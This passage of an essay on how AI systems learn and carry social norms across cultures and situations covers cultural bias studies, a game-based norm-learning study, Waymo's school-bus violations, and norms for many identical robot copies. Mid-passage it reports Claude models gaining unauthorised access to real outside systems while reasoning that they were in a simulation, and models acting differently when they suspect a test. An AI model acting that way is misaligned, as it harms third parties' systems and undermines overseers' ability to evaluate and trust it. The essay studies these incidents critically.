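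Getting etiquette right also doesn't prevent bias in a model's advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' answers to personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. Overall, the models were more individualistic than the people surveyed, with the largest gap for Nigeria. For Japan they were less individualistic, because they reproduced a traditional stereotype that current survey answers don't support. The overall bias toward individualism was stronger for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed for those about authority at work, so no single correction would remove it.

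Judging from pictures is harder still. In *NormViz* (2026), models had to say whether the behaviour in an image is acceptable in a given country. The best model scored only 25.3% when graded on groups of images. The paper attributes much of the problem to difficulty recognising culturally specific things in the image and connecting them with what the model knows. In EgoNormia, by contrast, perception caused few of the errors, probably because its scenes take less local knowledge to read. A stranger can see that someone is stuck in mud, but needs local knowledge to see that a gift has the wrong number of flowers.

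### Learning generosity from two groups

Unlike these tests, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a reward learned from a particular group's conduct. It used data from 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks make soup in separate halves of a kitchen, and each cook earns 10 points per soup. The cook on the right has to walk further for onions. The cook on the left can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the halves, but this takes time away from making soup.

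Participants played the left-hand cook in the first of three one-minute rounds. The right-hand cook was a program that asked for help, though participants thought it was a person.

| | Latino group | White group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| Onions shared per soup, first round | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Learned reward when the other cook has an onion | 0.27 | 0.08 |

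The difference between 0.24 and 0.14 is statistically significant, but at about 0.4 of a standard deviation it is small compared with the variation within each group. An agent that matched one group's average would still be too generous or too selfish for many of its members. Men also shared more than women, and the White group had far more women. The groups still differed after the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the agents on each group's play without adjusting for it, so the learned rewards may partly reflect gender.

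Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for each group. They used 2,958 sequences of moves from the first round, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it down. In 476 of them, the player put the onion on the bridge. The reward depends on 18 numbers that describe the scene, such as the cook's distance from the stove and whether the other cook has an onion. The learned rewards in the table are scaled so that having onions in one's own pot is worth 1.

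The first test of transfer used six new kitchen layouts. Giving an onion away takes fewer steps than cooking it in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. Without further training, the reward learned from Latino participants gave sharing a higher value relative to cooking in every layout. This comparison uses the rewards for typical paths, not a count of onions given away, and the researchers had no data on how people would play in the new layouts.

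The second test used a donation task instead of the kitchen task. At each step the agent keeps its savings or donates one unit to a poorer agent. Both have random expenses, and the agent loses a point of reward whenever its savings run out. The agent trained on data from Latino players donated more often than the one trained on data from White players, and this held when the researchers varied the length of the game and the expenses.

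The researchers linked the two tasks by hand, as in the experiment that moved norms from a shop to a factory yard. They replaced "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" and kept the values 0.27 and 0.08. This made the result almost inevitable, because an agent that gets more reward when the other has money will tend to give more away.

### A new task and a new group

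Whether a group's norms carry over to a new task is a separate question from whether they suit another group. To test whether they carry over, the researchers would have needed Latino and White participants to play the donation game as well. They acknowledge this, and say that if people's donations did not match the agents', the agents would be culturally misaligned. A mismatch is quite possible, since they cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently once the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

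It is also hard to guess what people would do in the agent's position. The agent receives an average of 10 units every 8 steps, or 1.25 per step, and spends 1.2 per step, so it has almost nothing to spare. Someone who readily gives away an onion in a game with no money at stake might not donate under those conditions.

The study has no evidence on the second question, because the researchers did not test how people in one group received the agent trained on the other group's play. White participants might well prefer the agent trained on Latino play, since it would give them more onions. An agent that copies a group's behavior learns only how the group acts, which can differ from what the group wants from a machine.

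Participants' behaviour was also less stable than the word "culture" suggests. The two cultural groups differed significantly only in the first round. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where half of them got help from the program. Those who got help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. One minute with a generous partner was enough to shift behaviour, as one would expect of a norm that depends on what others do. However, the learned reward has no input for how the partner behaved earlier.

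### Local learning and shared principles

Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, argues against building one set of values into every system. In a University of Washington report, he suggests that a company could adapt its model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The differences between 90 societies support his view, as do the errors about Nigeria and Japan, which a model might avoid by learning from people in those countries. Learning locally could also help a model keep up as norms change.

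But it would absorb a community's prejudices along with its manners, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge. They propose filters that block discriminatory or unlawful behaviour. Someone has to decide what the filters block, and can't base that decision on the same local data, so their proposal relies on some outside principles.

Two studies provide evidence that people share such principles. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same broad pattern in every country, though its strength varied. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* compared people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Brazil, and found that they agree on which arguments bear on which moral questions,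 even though their opinions on those questions may differ.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we write the norm reward as a weighted sum:

R_norm(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

Each *f* measures one consideration, such as harm, fairness or respect, and each *w* is the weight given to that consideration. People everywhere might share the considerations but weight them differently. This fits the survey of everyday norms, in which how much societies prioritize care, liberty and purity helps explain how their norms differ. If so, a robot that moves to a new place could keep the considerations and relearn a few weights, which would take far less data than relearning every norm.

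Michael's empty plate shows where this fails. Hosts in many countries want guests to show appreciation, so the consideration and its weight may both be the same, but the act that expresses it differs. An empty plate scores high on *f* for respect in one country and low in another, and no change to the weights can correct that. A robot may therefore learn what to care about from shared principles, but it still needs local knowledge to recognise respect or rudeness.

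### What people say and what they do

Most of this evidence is judgements of imaginary or recorded situations. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* points out that such ratings capture how people think one should behave. They don't measure how people do behave, what they expect of others or how they punish violations. On Bicchieri's definition, a social norm depends on what people expect of others. A survey could find that everyone on a ward disapproves of taking trolleys past sleeping patients, but miss that they all do it and expect each other to.

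Choosing between stated and observed norms is also a decision about values. The Moral Machine's visitors strongly preferred to spare the young, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age. A car that learned this preference from the survey would break the German rule. A government can learn from the survey that the rule may be unpopular, but not whether it is wrong.

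The onion game has the opposite limitation. It recorded what people did, not what they thought they should do. One participant who kept every onion may have seen nothing wrong with it, while another may have felt guilty but wanted the points. These two people would probably want different things from a robot. A robot's owner could find out what staff want by recording how they behave and then asking which of those acts the robot should copy.

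## Observations of deployed systems in unfamiliar conditions

Surveys and kitchen games do not establish how a machine will behave among people who never signed up for a study. Field records help because the conditions really did change, often in ways no researcher had thought to test, and the mistakes could have hurt someone. But these records are poor evidence about causes. Nobody runs a second copy of the system under the old conditions for comparison, companies seldom publish what their systems were trained on, and failures are recorded only if somebody notices and reports them.

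A deployed system that breaks a norm, such as a delivery robot that cuts someone off, may have learned the wrong norm or given the right one too little weight. It may also have misread the situation, in which case it needs better perception. Outsiders can see the behaviour, but to learn its cause they mostly depend on what the company tells them.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has extended its stop sign, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the next month. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened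 before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers to Waymo, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. One car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

The rule about stopping for school buses is hard to learn from experience, though it ought to transfer easily because it is a written law and the bus signals when it applies. Drivers usually go around a stopped bus or make room for it, but they have to stop when a school bus has its lights flashing. Recordings of ordinary traffic would also include many bad examples, since School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

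Rare situations are also hard to test. Suppose a car wrongly passes the bus in 1% of encounters. A test with 50 encounters has about a 60% chance of showing no failures, and testers would need about 300 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### What Waymo found

Waymo attributes the problem to how its software ranked two behaviors, rather than to a failure to learn the rule. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the affected cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus. Waymo also designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. The fix stops the software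 from ranking clearing the path above staying stopped.

On this account, the system misread the situation and then let a second norm, rather than the task of finishing the trip, outweigh the norm it should have followed. The hospital robot could fail in the same way if it had learned both to stand still while nurses lift a patient and to keep out of the way of beds. If an update made it predict that a parked bed was about to move, it might drive off through the middle of the group. Neither norm would have changed, so this kind of failure is easy to miss when testing an update.

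Waymo's account fits the Atlanta incident, where the car stopped first, but it is the company's account of its own fault, and it leaves out whether engineers wrote the priorities by hand or the software learned them. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Waymo released the software just as schools were reopening, and the returning buses would have led to more incidents even with unchanged software. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). If any of those happened before the August release, they had another cause.

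### After the fix

Waymo installed the fix between November 5 and 17, 2025, and in December formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after November 5, when, according to the district, Waymo assured it by letter that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January. That is about 0.6 violations a week since the district's letter, or somewhat more excluding school holidays. The rate in Austin therefore seems to have fallen by about half, though a change in the number of cars would also affect it.

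One of the later violations had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary finding by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reports that five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus.

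In this incident, a person misperceived the context. The evidence is good because investigators have the video and the exchange. The incident also shows that the earlier argument for letting a robot ask when it is unsure assumes that whoever answers can see the situation at least as well as the robot can.

Talk1370, a local radio station, reported another violation on March 25. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

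Most of NHTSA's incidents came after the fix, so it did not remove every cause, but it may still have lowered the incident rate considerably. The August software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the new inquiry began about fifty weeks after that. Assuming the incidents cover that whole period, the weekly rate fell by roughly four fifths if just over half of them came after the fix, but hardly at all if 85% did.

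Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), but citations are an incomplete measure, and schools were on holiday for part of that time. In January, the company's chief safety officer expressed confidence that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Comparing Waymo's 24 violations with the thousands by other drivers gives only weak evidence for this, because Waymo runs so few of Austin's vehicles. Checking the claim would require the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars had encountered, which regulators requested in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

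### Moving to other cities

The same company's cars broke the school-bus law in Austin and Atlanta, while the Los Angeles school district told Education Week that it had no documented violations. These reports do not establish that the norm transferred to Los Angeles but not to the other two cities, because violations can go undocumented where nobody is filming. Cameras mounted on school buses revealed the violations in Austin. Several other districts did not say whether they had documented any.

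State laws on stopping for school buses differ, particularly for wide or divided roads. The January incident happened on an undivided five-lane street, where Texas law required the oncoming Waymo car to stop. A car that had learned a looser rule for wide roads in another state would drive on, and its sensors would register nothing unusual. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varies by location, but neither Waymo's recall report nor the preliminary findings on the January incident cite a rule carried over from elsewhere as a cause.

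Robotaxi companies also avoid relying on unaided transfer by limiting the areas and conditions in which their cars operate. In May 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Until it had a full remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. A smooth launch in a new city is therefore partly evidence of good preparation.

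A fairer test would run the same version of the software in two states with different laws and count violations per stopped bus. Informal customs, such as who gives way when two lanes merge, would be harder to study because police rarely cite drivers for breaking them. The school-bus records also come from one country, so they can't show how a driving system would handle another country's customs.

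### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In some security tests of Anthropic's Claude models, whether an action was acceptable depended on whether the computers the model could reach were real, which is harder to see than the flashing lights that show the school-bus rule applies. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The prompts described a hacking exercise in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. No prompt listed which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic reran three of the incidents from various points, sometimes changing the evidence the model saw. The last column gives the explanation that best fits these results.

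| Model | What it took its situation to be | What happened in reruns | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence against it | Clearer evidence made little difference; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | Norm outweighed by the task |
| Internal research model | A copy of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped | It carried on in most reruns | Context misperceived, with pressure from the task |
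| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | It went ahead much less often when clues suggested it had no authorisation | Permission misperceived |

Anthropic has not yet studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied on what the models wrote. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

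The best evidence of bias comes from showing other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the task. So the model could interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when it had a reason to misread it.

Mistaking a real target for a simulated one is also less of an excuse when the possible harm is large. Suppose an action gains 1 point if the target is simulated and does 100 points of damage if it is real. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is real is below about 1%. A model that goes ahead because the target is *probably* simulated has given the norm too little weight, even if its estimate is reasonable. Several times, when Mythos 5 saw signs that the target was real, it noted that its next step would work either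 way, which suggests that it was considering whether the step would succeed and not whether it would do harm.

A separate incident supports this reading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access in its own exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then rebuilt the situation as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Like the tractor drivers that flattened animals, these models could state the relevant fact but did not act on it.

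Mythos 5 had probably not simply failed to learn the norm, because it stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. It is less certain how much of its behaviour came from misperception and how much from pressure to complete the task. The prompts had supplied the false context, so anyone given the same instructions would have started from the same mistake. Anthropic's evidence from the model's internals, which might have shown what the model represented as true, was weak.

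The incidents also show how incomplete such records are. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A second search covered about 481 million and found no others as serious.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers would like to catch such behaviour before release, but a model may act differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

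A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or behaving differently because of it. But at the reported rate, only 40 of 1,000 test cases would show how the model acts when it does not consider this, which limits what a clean result can prove. If it behaved well in all 40, its true failure rate in such cases could still be as high as about 7%. The 40 are also unlikely to be typical, since something about them made the model less suspicious.

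There is little evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of testing had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

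Treating a situation as a test can improve or worsen a model's behavior. Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 justified doing harm on the grounds that nothing was real. Test results may therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous, and no standard correction will fit both.

Anthropic's attempt to measure progress since the incidents has this problem. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved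 training or because they recognise the test. Running each scenario with and without a line like peralice's, and publishing the difference, would at least show how much a model's behaviour depends on what it is told about being watched.

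## Situations that no human has faced

Texas law required the robotaxi to stop for the school bus, and any security professional could have said that the Claude models should stay out of a stranger's computers. In other situations, nobody can yet say what an AI agent should do, because no person has faced them.

Suppose a hospital group runs 1,000 delivery robots on the same program. One morning, a printing fault blurs the label on every robot's parcel. Each robot can phone the group's duty pharmacist, and a quick question to a colleague was always good manners in the office. But the pharmacist can take only about seven calls an hour before patients start waiting for their medicine. Because the robots share the same program and information, if one phones, they all do.

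The argument that learned norms fail here has three premises:

1. A norm model learns from what people do and what they judge acceptable.
2. Some situations open to AI agents, such as acting in 1,000 copies at once, have no human precedent.
3. The human data therefore fit several rules that disagree about the new situation, and more data of the same kind cannot choose among them.

| Rule that fits the office data | Calls allowed to a single robot | Calls allowed to 1,000 copies |
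|---|---|---|
| Each body may ask a quick question | 1 | 1,000 |
| Each decision-maker may ask a quick question | 1 | 1 |
| Anyone may ask until the pharmacist is overloaded | 1 | About 7 |

Each person is both one body and one decision-maker, so recordings of office staff can't distinguish the first two rules. The data may favour the last rule over the first, since people hold back when a colleague is busy. But at nine o'clock the pharmacist's line is free, so a copy that checks the line has no reason to wait. Nobody can supply the missing example here, as somebody could have in the simulated worlds with gaps in coverage.

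### How far the premises hold

Norm models can learn from more than recordings of people. Stuart Armstrong writes in *Beyond the human training distribution* that people have preferences about imagined situations as well as real ones. A norm model can draw on stories about duplicates and arguments about fairness in broad text, and on rules that designers write outright. However, the stories were not written to settle practical questions such as who may phone a pharmacist.

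The claim about precedent is weaker. A call-centre manager who writes a script for 1,000 employees also makes one decision that produces 1,000 calls, and people hold the manager responsible for the total. So the robots have at least two precedents, the polite colleague and the manager, which conflict. Armstrong gives a stranger example, in which an AI running a company creates semi-sentient teddy bears partly from human brain tissue. People would judge the bears by comparing them with pets, servants or medical uses of tissue, and Armstrong notes that their judgment may depend on which comparison comes to mind first.

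The claim about data has the best support. In people, bodies and decision-makers occur together, just as closed doors and the need for quiet did in the office. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) state in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* that more data from the same distribution cannot correct a model that relies on such a cue.

Different training data can help. Teney and colleagues trained models on counterfactual pairs with different labels. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two models that answer questions about images handled unfamiliar kinds of misleading cues better after training on many other kinds, but got worse at questions without such cues. However, the image questions had right answers to train on. A useful pair for the robots would contrast 1,000 calls from 1,000 people with 1,000 calls from copies of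 one program, and someone would first have to decide how to label the second.

### Asking "what if everyone did that?"

People also meet new situations, and they often work out what to do without an example to copy. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people sometimes judge an act by imagining that everyone felt free to do it. They call this universalization and model it as follows:

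P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ · (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and U(n) is everyone's total welfare if they all did it. τ measures how strongly welfare affects the judgement, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. With τ at 1 and β at 0, an act that would raise total welfare by 2 points if all *n* people did it has an 88% chance of approval, and one that would lower it by 2 points has a 12% chance.

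In the main experiment's scenario, 20 people are fishing on holiday when a more powerful hook comes on sale. The lake can cope if fewer than three of them use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. When the others all wanted the hook but held back to protect the fish, only 44% did. John's choice has the same effect in both versions, so participants who cared only about real consequences would have had no reason to answer differently.

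A follow-up tested whether participants were inferring a local custom from the others' restraint. The others always wanted the hook and always refrained from using it, but in one version the lake could support any number of hooks. Approval was 93% in that version, compared with 51% when overfishing was possible. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died, but approval fell from 71% to 42% when the fishers also wanted to do what he was doing. Participants therefore seem to have considered everyone's welfare and not just John's.

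This is good evidence that people can construct a norm where no rule exists, but they don't all construct the same one. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested people, 55% of participants approved every time, 18% disapproved every time, and only 27% changed their answers. The researchers excluded half of the participants for failing control questions. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar but weaker tendency in stories such as one about taking stones from a path. About 14% changed their answer in the predicted direction, 6% changed it in the opposite direction, and the rest gave the same answer to both stories.

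Universalization suits identical copies better than it suits people. John can be the only person who uses the hook, but if one copy decides to phone, the others will too, so imagining that every copy phones predicts what will happen. The copies should clearly not all phone, but if none of them does, nobody reports the fault. One solution is for each copy to phone with a probability of 0.3%. The pharmacist would then get three calls on average, with about a 1% chance of more than seven and a 5% chance of none. People seldom decide by lottery whether to ask a colleague a question, so one would not learn this solution from office recordings.

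The harder problem is choosing which rule to universalize. Levine and colleagues do not settle how people derive a general rule from John's act. The rule could cover everybody, everybody named John, or everybody on a particular date. Suppose five of the robots carry urgent drugs. "Robots with urgent drugs may phone" leads to five calls and passes the test, while "robots with blurred labels may phone" leads to 1,000 and fails it. Both rules cover a call from any of those five robots, so the reasoning is ambiguous in the same way as the data.

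Ways of reasoning other than universalization may give different answers. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* lists universalization alongside virtual bargaining, in which people imagine what everyone affected would agree to. A pharmacist in such a bargain might refuse all calls and ask for a single email.

### When people break familiar rules

People also reason about exceptions to rules they already have. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, analysed 301 people's answers about 25 reasons for jumping a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. One reason was that a customer eating soup had dropped his spoon and needed another. Approval varied by degrees and was not explained by any simple rule, such as letting people skip the queue if they don't want the main service.

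Participants also rated each act's effects. Approval was most closely related to their ratings of how things would go if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. This fits universalization, but it is only a correlation, and people who already disapprove of an act may expect worse results from it. Queues are also familiar, so the study shows more about how people refine a norm than how they create one.

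*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested whether language models could predict such judgements. Its test, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short stories about three rules. The first forbids jumping queues. The second forbids interfering with a neighbour's property, and a stranger offers a man called Hank up to a million dollars to break the rule. The third is an invented summer camp rule that bans "cannonball" jumps into the pool, either so that splashes don't ruin the children's art or so that noise doesn't distract them. In one story a child is fleeing a bee, and 70% of people said she could jump.

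The researchers also built MoralCoT, a series of questions that ask the language model InstructGPT about the rule's purpose and who gains or loses before it gives a verdict. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many cases of each answer a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that answer.

| Method | Queues | Property | Invented pool rule | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
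| Random guessing | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Always forbidding the exception | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 | 46.0 |
| InstructGPT | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| Delphi++, an extended Delphi | 36.6 | 70.6 | 40.8 | 58.3 |
| MoralCoT | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |

MoralCoT's advantage came mostly from the queue cases. On the property cases it did no better than a program that always says no, and on the invented rule, the closest case here to a new norm, it beat random guessing by less than six points. InstructGPT also did about as badly as random guessing at judging whether an act would defeat a rule's purpose, and it sometimes banned the jump even on a day without an art class. Training on the reasons for norms is meant to improve this ability.

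These models date from 2022, and current models are much better at judging short stories, as the recent results on local etiquette show. But even a perfect score on MoralExceptQA would show only that a model can predict how people in the United States judge situations they can easily imagine.

It also wouldn't show how the model acts. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models matched items as both multiple-choice questions and tasks to carry out, and found very different values in the two formats. A model might therefore answer that 1,000 copies shouldn't phone at once, but still phone when carrying out the task. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) raises the further objection that a machine capable of moral reasoning might arrive at values unlike ours.

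### Noticing that a concept no longer fits

A more cautious program would detect that "one caller" no longer means what it did in the office, and would ask someone what to do. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses the first half of this problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

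The proposed solution translates each state in the new model into a mixture of states in the old one and gives it the average of their values:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

φ(o | s) is the share of old state *o* in the mixture for new state *s*. A search chooses these shares, along with a translation in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other and both predict the same observations.

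De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end with the same end of the old corridor. It matched the second square with the old second, the fourth with the old third, and split the middle square almost evenly between those two old squares. So the agent's goal remained the right-hand end, as one would hope.

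A norm could translate less well. Suppose the robot may wait only in the left half of the corridor, the first two of the original four squares. The translation makes the new middle square about half permitted. This correctly identifies the square that the old norm doesn't settle, but it can't determine whether the robot may wait there.

Even locating the gap is difficult in the case of the 1,000 robots. A model of the world with 1,000 agents that happen to behave alike predicts the same phone calls as a model with one agent that has 1,000 bodies, so choosing a translation for its predictions doesn't favor either count. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

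Armstrong calls the same kind of breakdown model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) describes the response, which is to extend a learned concept safely beyond the situations it came from. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places these changes on a continuum. It runs from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where he concedes that "it's really not clear what to do".

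*CoinRun*, which Armstrong co-wrote, tests the idea in the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. After the agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, its algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
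| Pursues the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The agent needed a person to choose only once, between two pictures of high-scoring situations. This is evidence that a system can find the ambiguity and ask about it. But the algorithm is proprietary, the test covers one game, and the person already knew that the coin was the goal. If the program showed the pharmacist pictures of one call and of 1,000 calls, she could say which she preferred, but not how many callers the copies count as or what they owe to the patients whose parcels are waiting.

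*Value generalisation theory of change* argues that an AI that defers to people faces the same problem as one that judges for itself. A person needs a summary of the situation, and someone has to decide what goes in it, such as whether to mention that insects or language models might suffer. The person should also answer free of pressure, but pressure is hard to define. "Do this or your child dies", with no time for an explanation, puts pressure on a parent, but the parent would want to hear it if it were true.

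Running many copies of a program adds two practical difficulties. Each robot sees a blurred label and an available telephone line, and both look ordinary, so the program has to be told or work out how many copies face the same choice. And if 1,000 copies each ask a person because they are uncertain, they cause the overload they were trying to avoid.

### Rules that somebody has to make

Perhaps the community has yet to create a right answer for the program to work out. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define a norm by a community's established pattern of approval and disapproval among strangers. No such pattern exists yet for 1,000 copies phoning at once, so by this definition the norm model has not missed the right answer. Bicchieri's definition leads to the same conclusion, because people have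 no settled expectations of the copies.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish implicit norms, which people recognise but can't state precisely, from explicit ones, which they can put into words. Explicit norms matter most where no custom exists. Someone playing a card game for the first time, for example, depends on the rules they have just been told. Institutions can also change explicit norms deliberately. Leibo and colleagues list ethics boards, trade associations, groups of fishers and the miners of the 1848 California gold rush among the groups that have made such rules. Medieval Iceland had no central enforcement. An elected law speaker recited the law and settled disputes about its content, and victims had the right to prosecute offenders themselves.

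The hospital group could likewise decide that one robot reports any shared fault and that all the robots together make at most six calls an hour. Such a detailed rule is more useful than a maxim like "do unto others", which Leibo and colleagues consider too short to cover complicated situations. The people who rate the robots' behaviour could then bring the rule into a norm reward. Leibo and colleagues point out that raters, like jurors, can apply the rules they are given instead of their own preferences.

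The case for this view is an argument supported by history. The view explains why more recordings don't help, but reasoning is still needed, because the committee that sets the limit has to ask what would happen if every robot phoned. The view also offers little guidance at nine o'clock, before any committee has met.

Critics raised other objections in the discussion of *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever ...*, an essay based on the same theory. One commenter expects superhuman AI before 2028 and doubts that people will stay in control for long afterwards, in which case nobody could enforce the rules. The theory's authors had considered machine-only societies unlikely on Earth, but one of them agreed in reply that this forecast doesn't really follow from the theory.

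Another commenter objected that some practices are atrocities even if a community treats them as essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards can keep bad behaviour in place, so a rule isn't good just because it came from an institution. The hospital group might choose a limit that suits its own wards but leaves another hospital's patients waiting for the same pharmacist.

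### Testing without a right answer

Researchers can still test parts of a norm model's behaviour when nobody knows the correct verdict. They could tell the model that 1, 5, 10 or 1,000 copies face the same choice and count the calls it makes. Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested fishers in a similar way. Any acceptable rule has to prevent an overload, so researchers could score the total number of calls without agreeing on which robots should make them. The *Agent-ValueBench* results are a reason to let the copies act in a simulation instead of asking one copy for a verdict.

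A second test would describe the same case in different words, such as "1,000 robots that run the same program" and "one program that controls 1,000 robots". If the verdict changes with the wording, or with whether the prompt mentions the polite colleague or the call-centre manager first, the model has no stable norm for the case. This test only measures consistency, so a model could pass it and still give a bad verdict.

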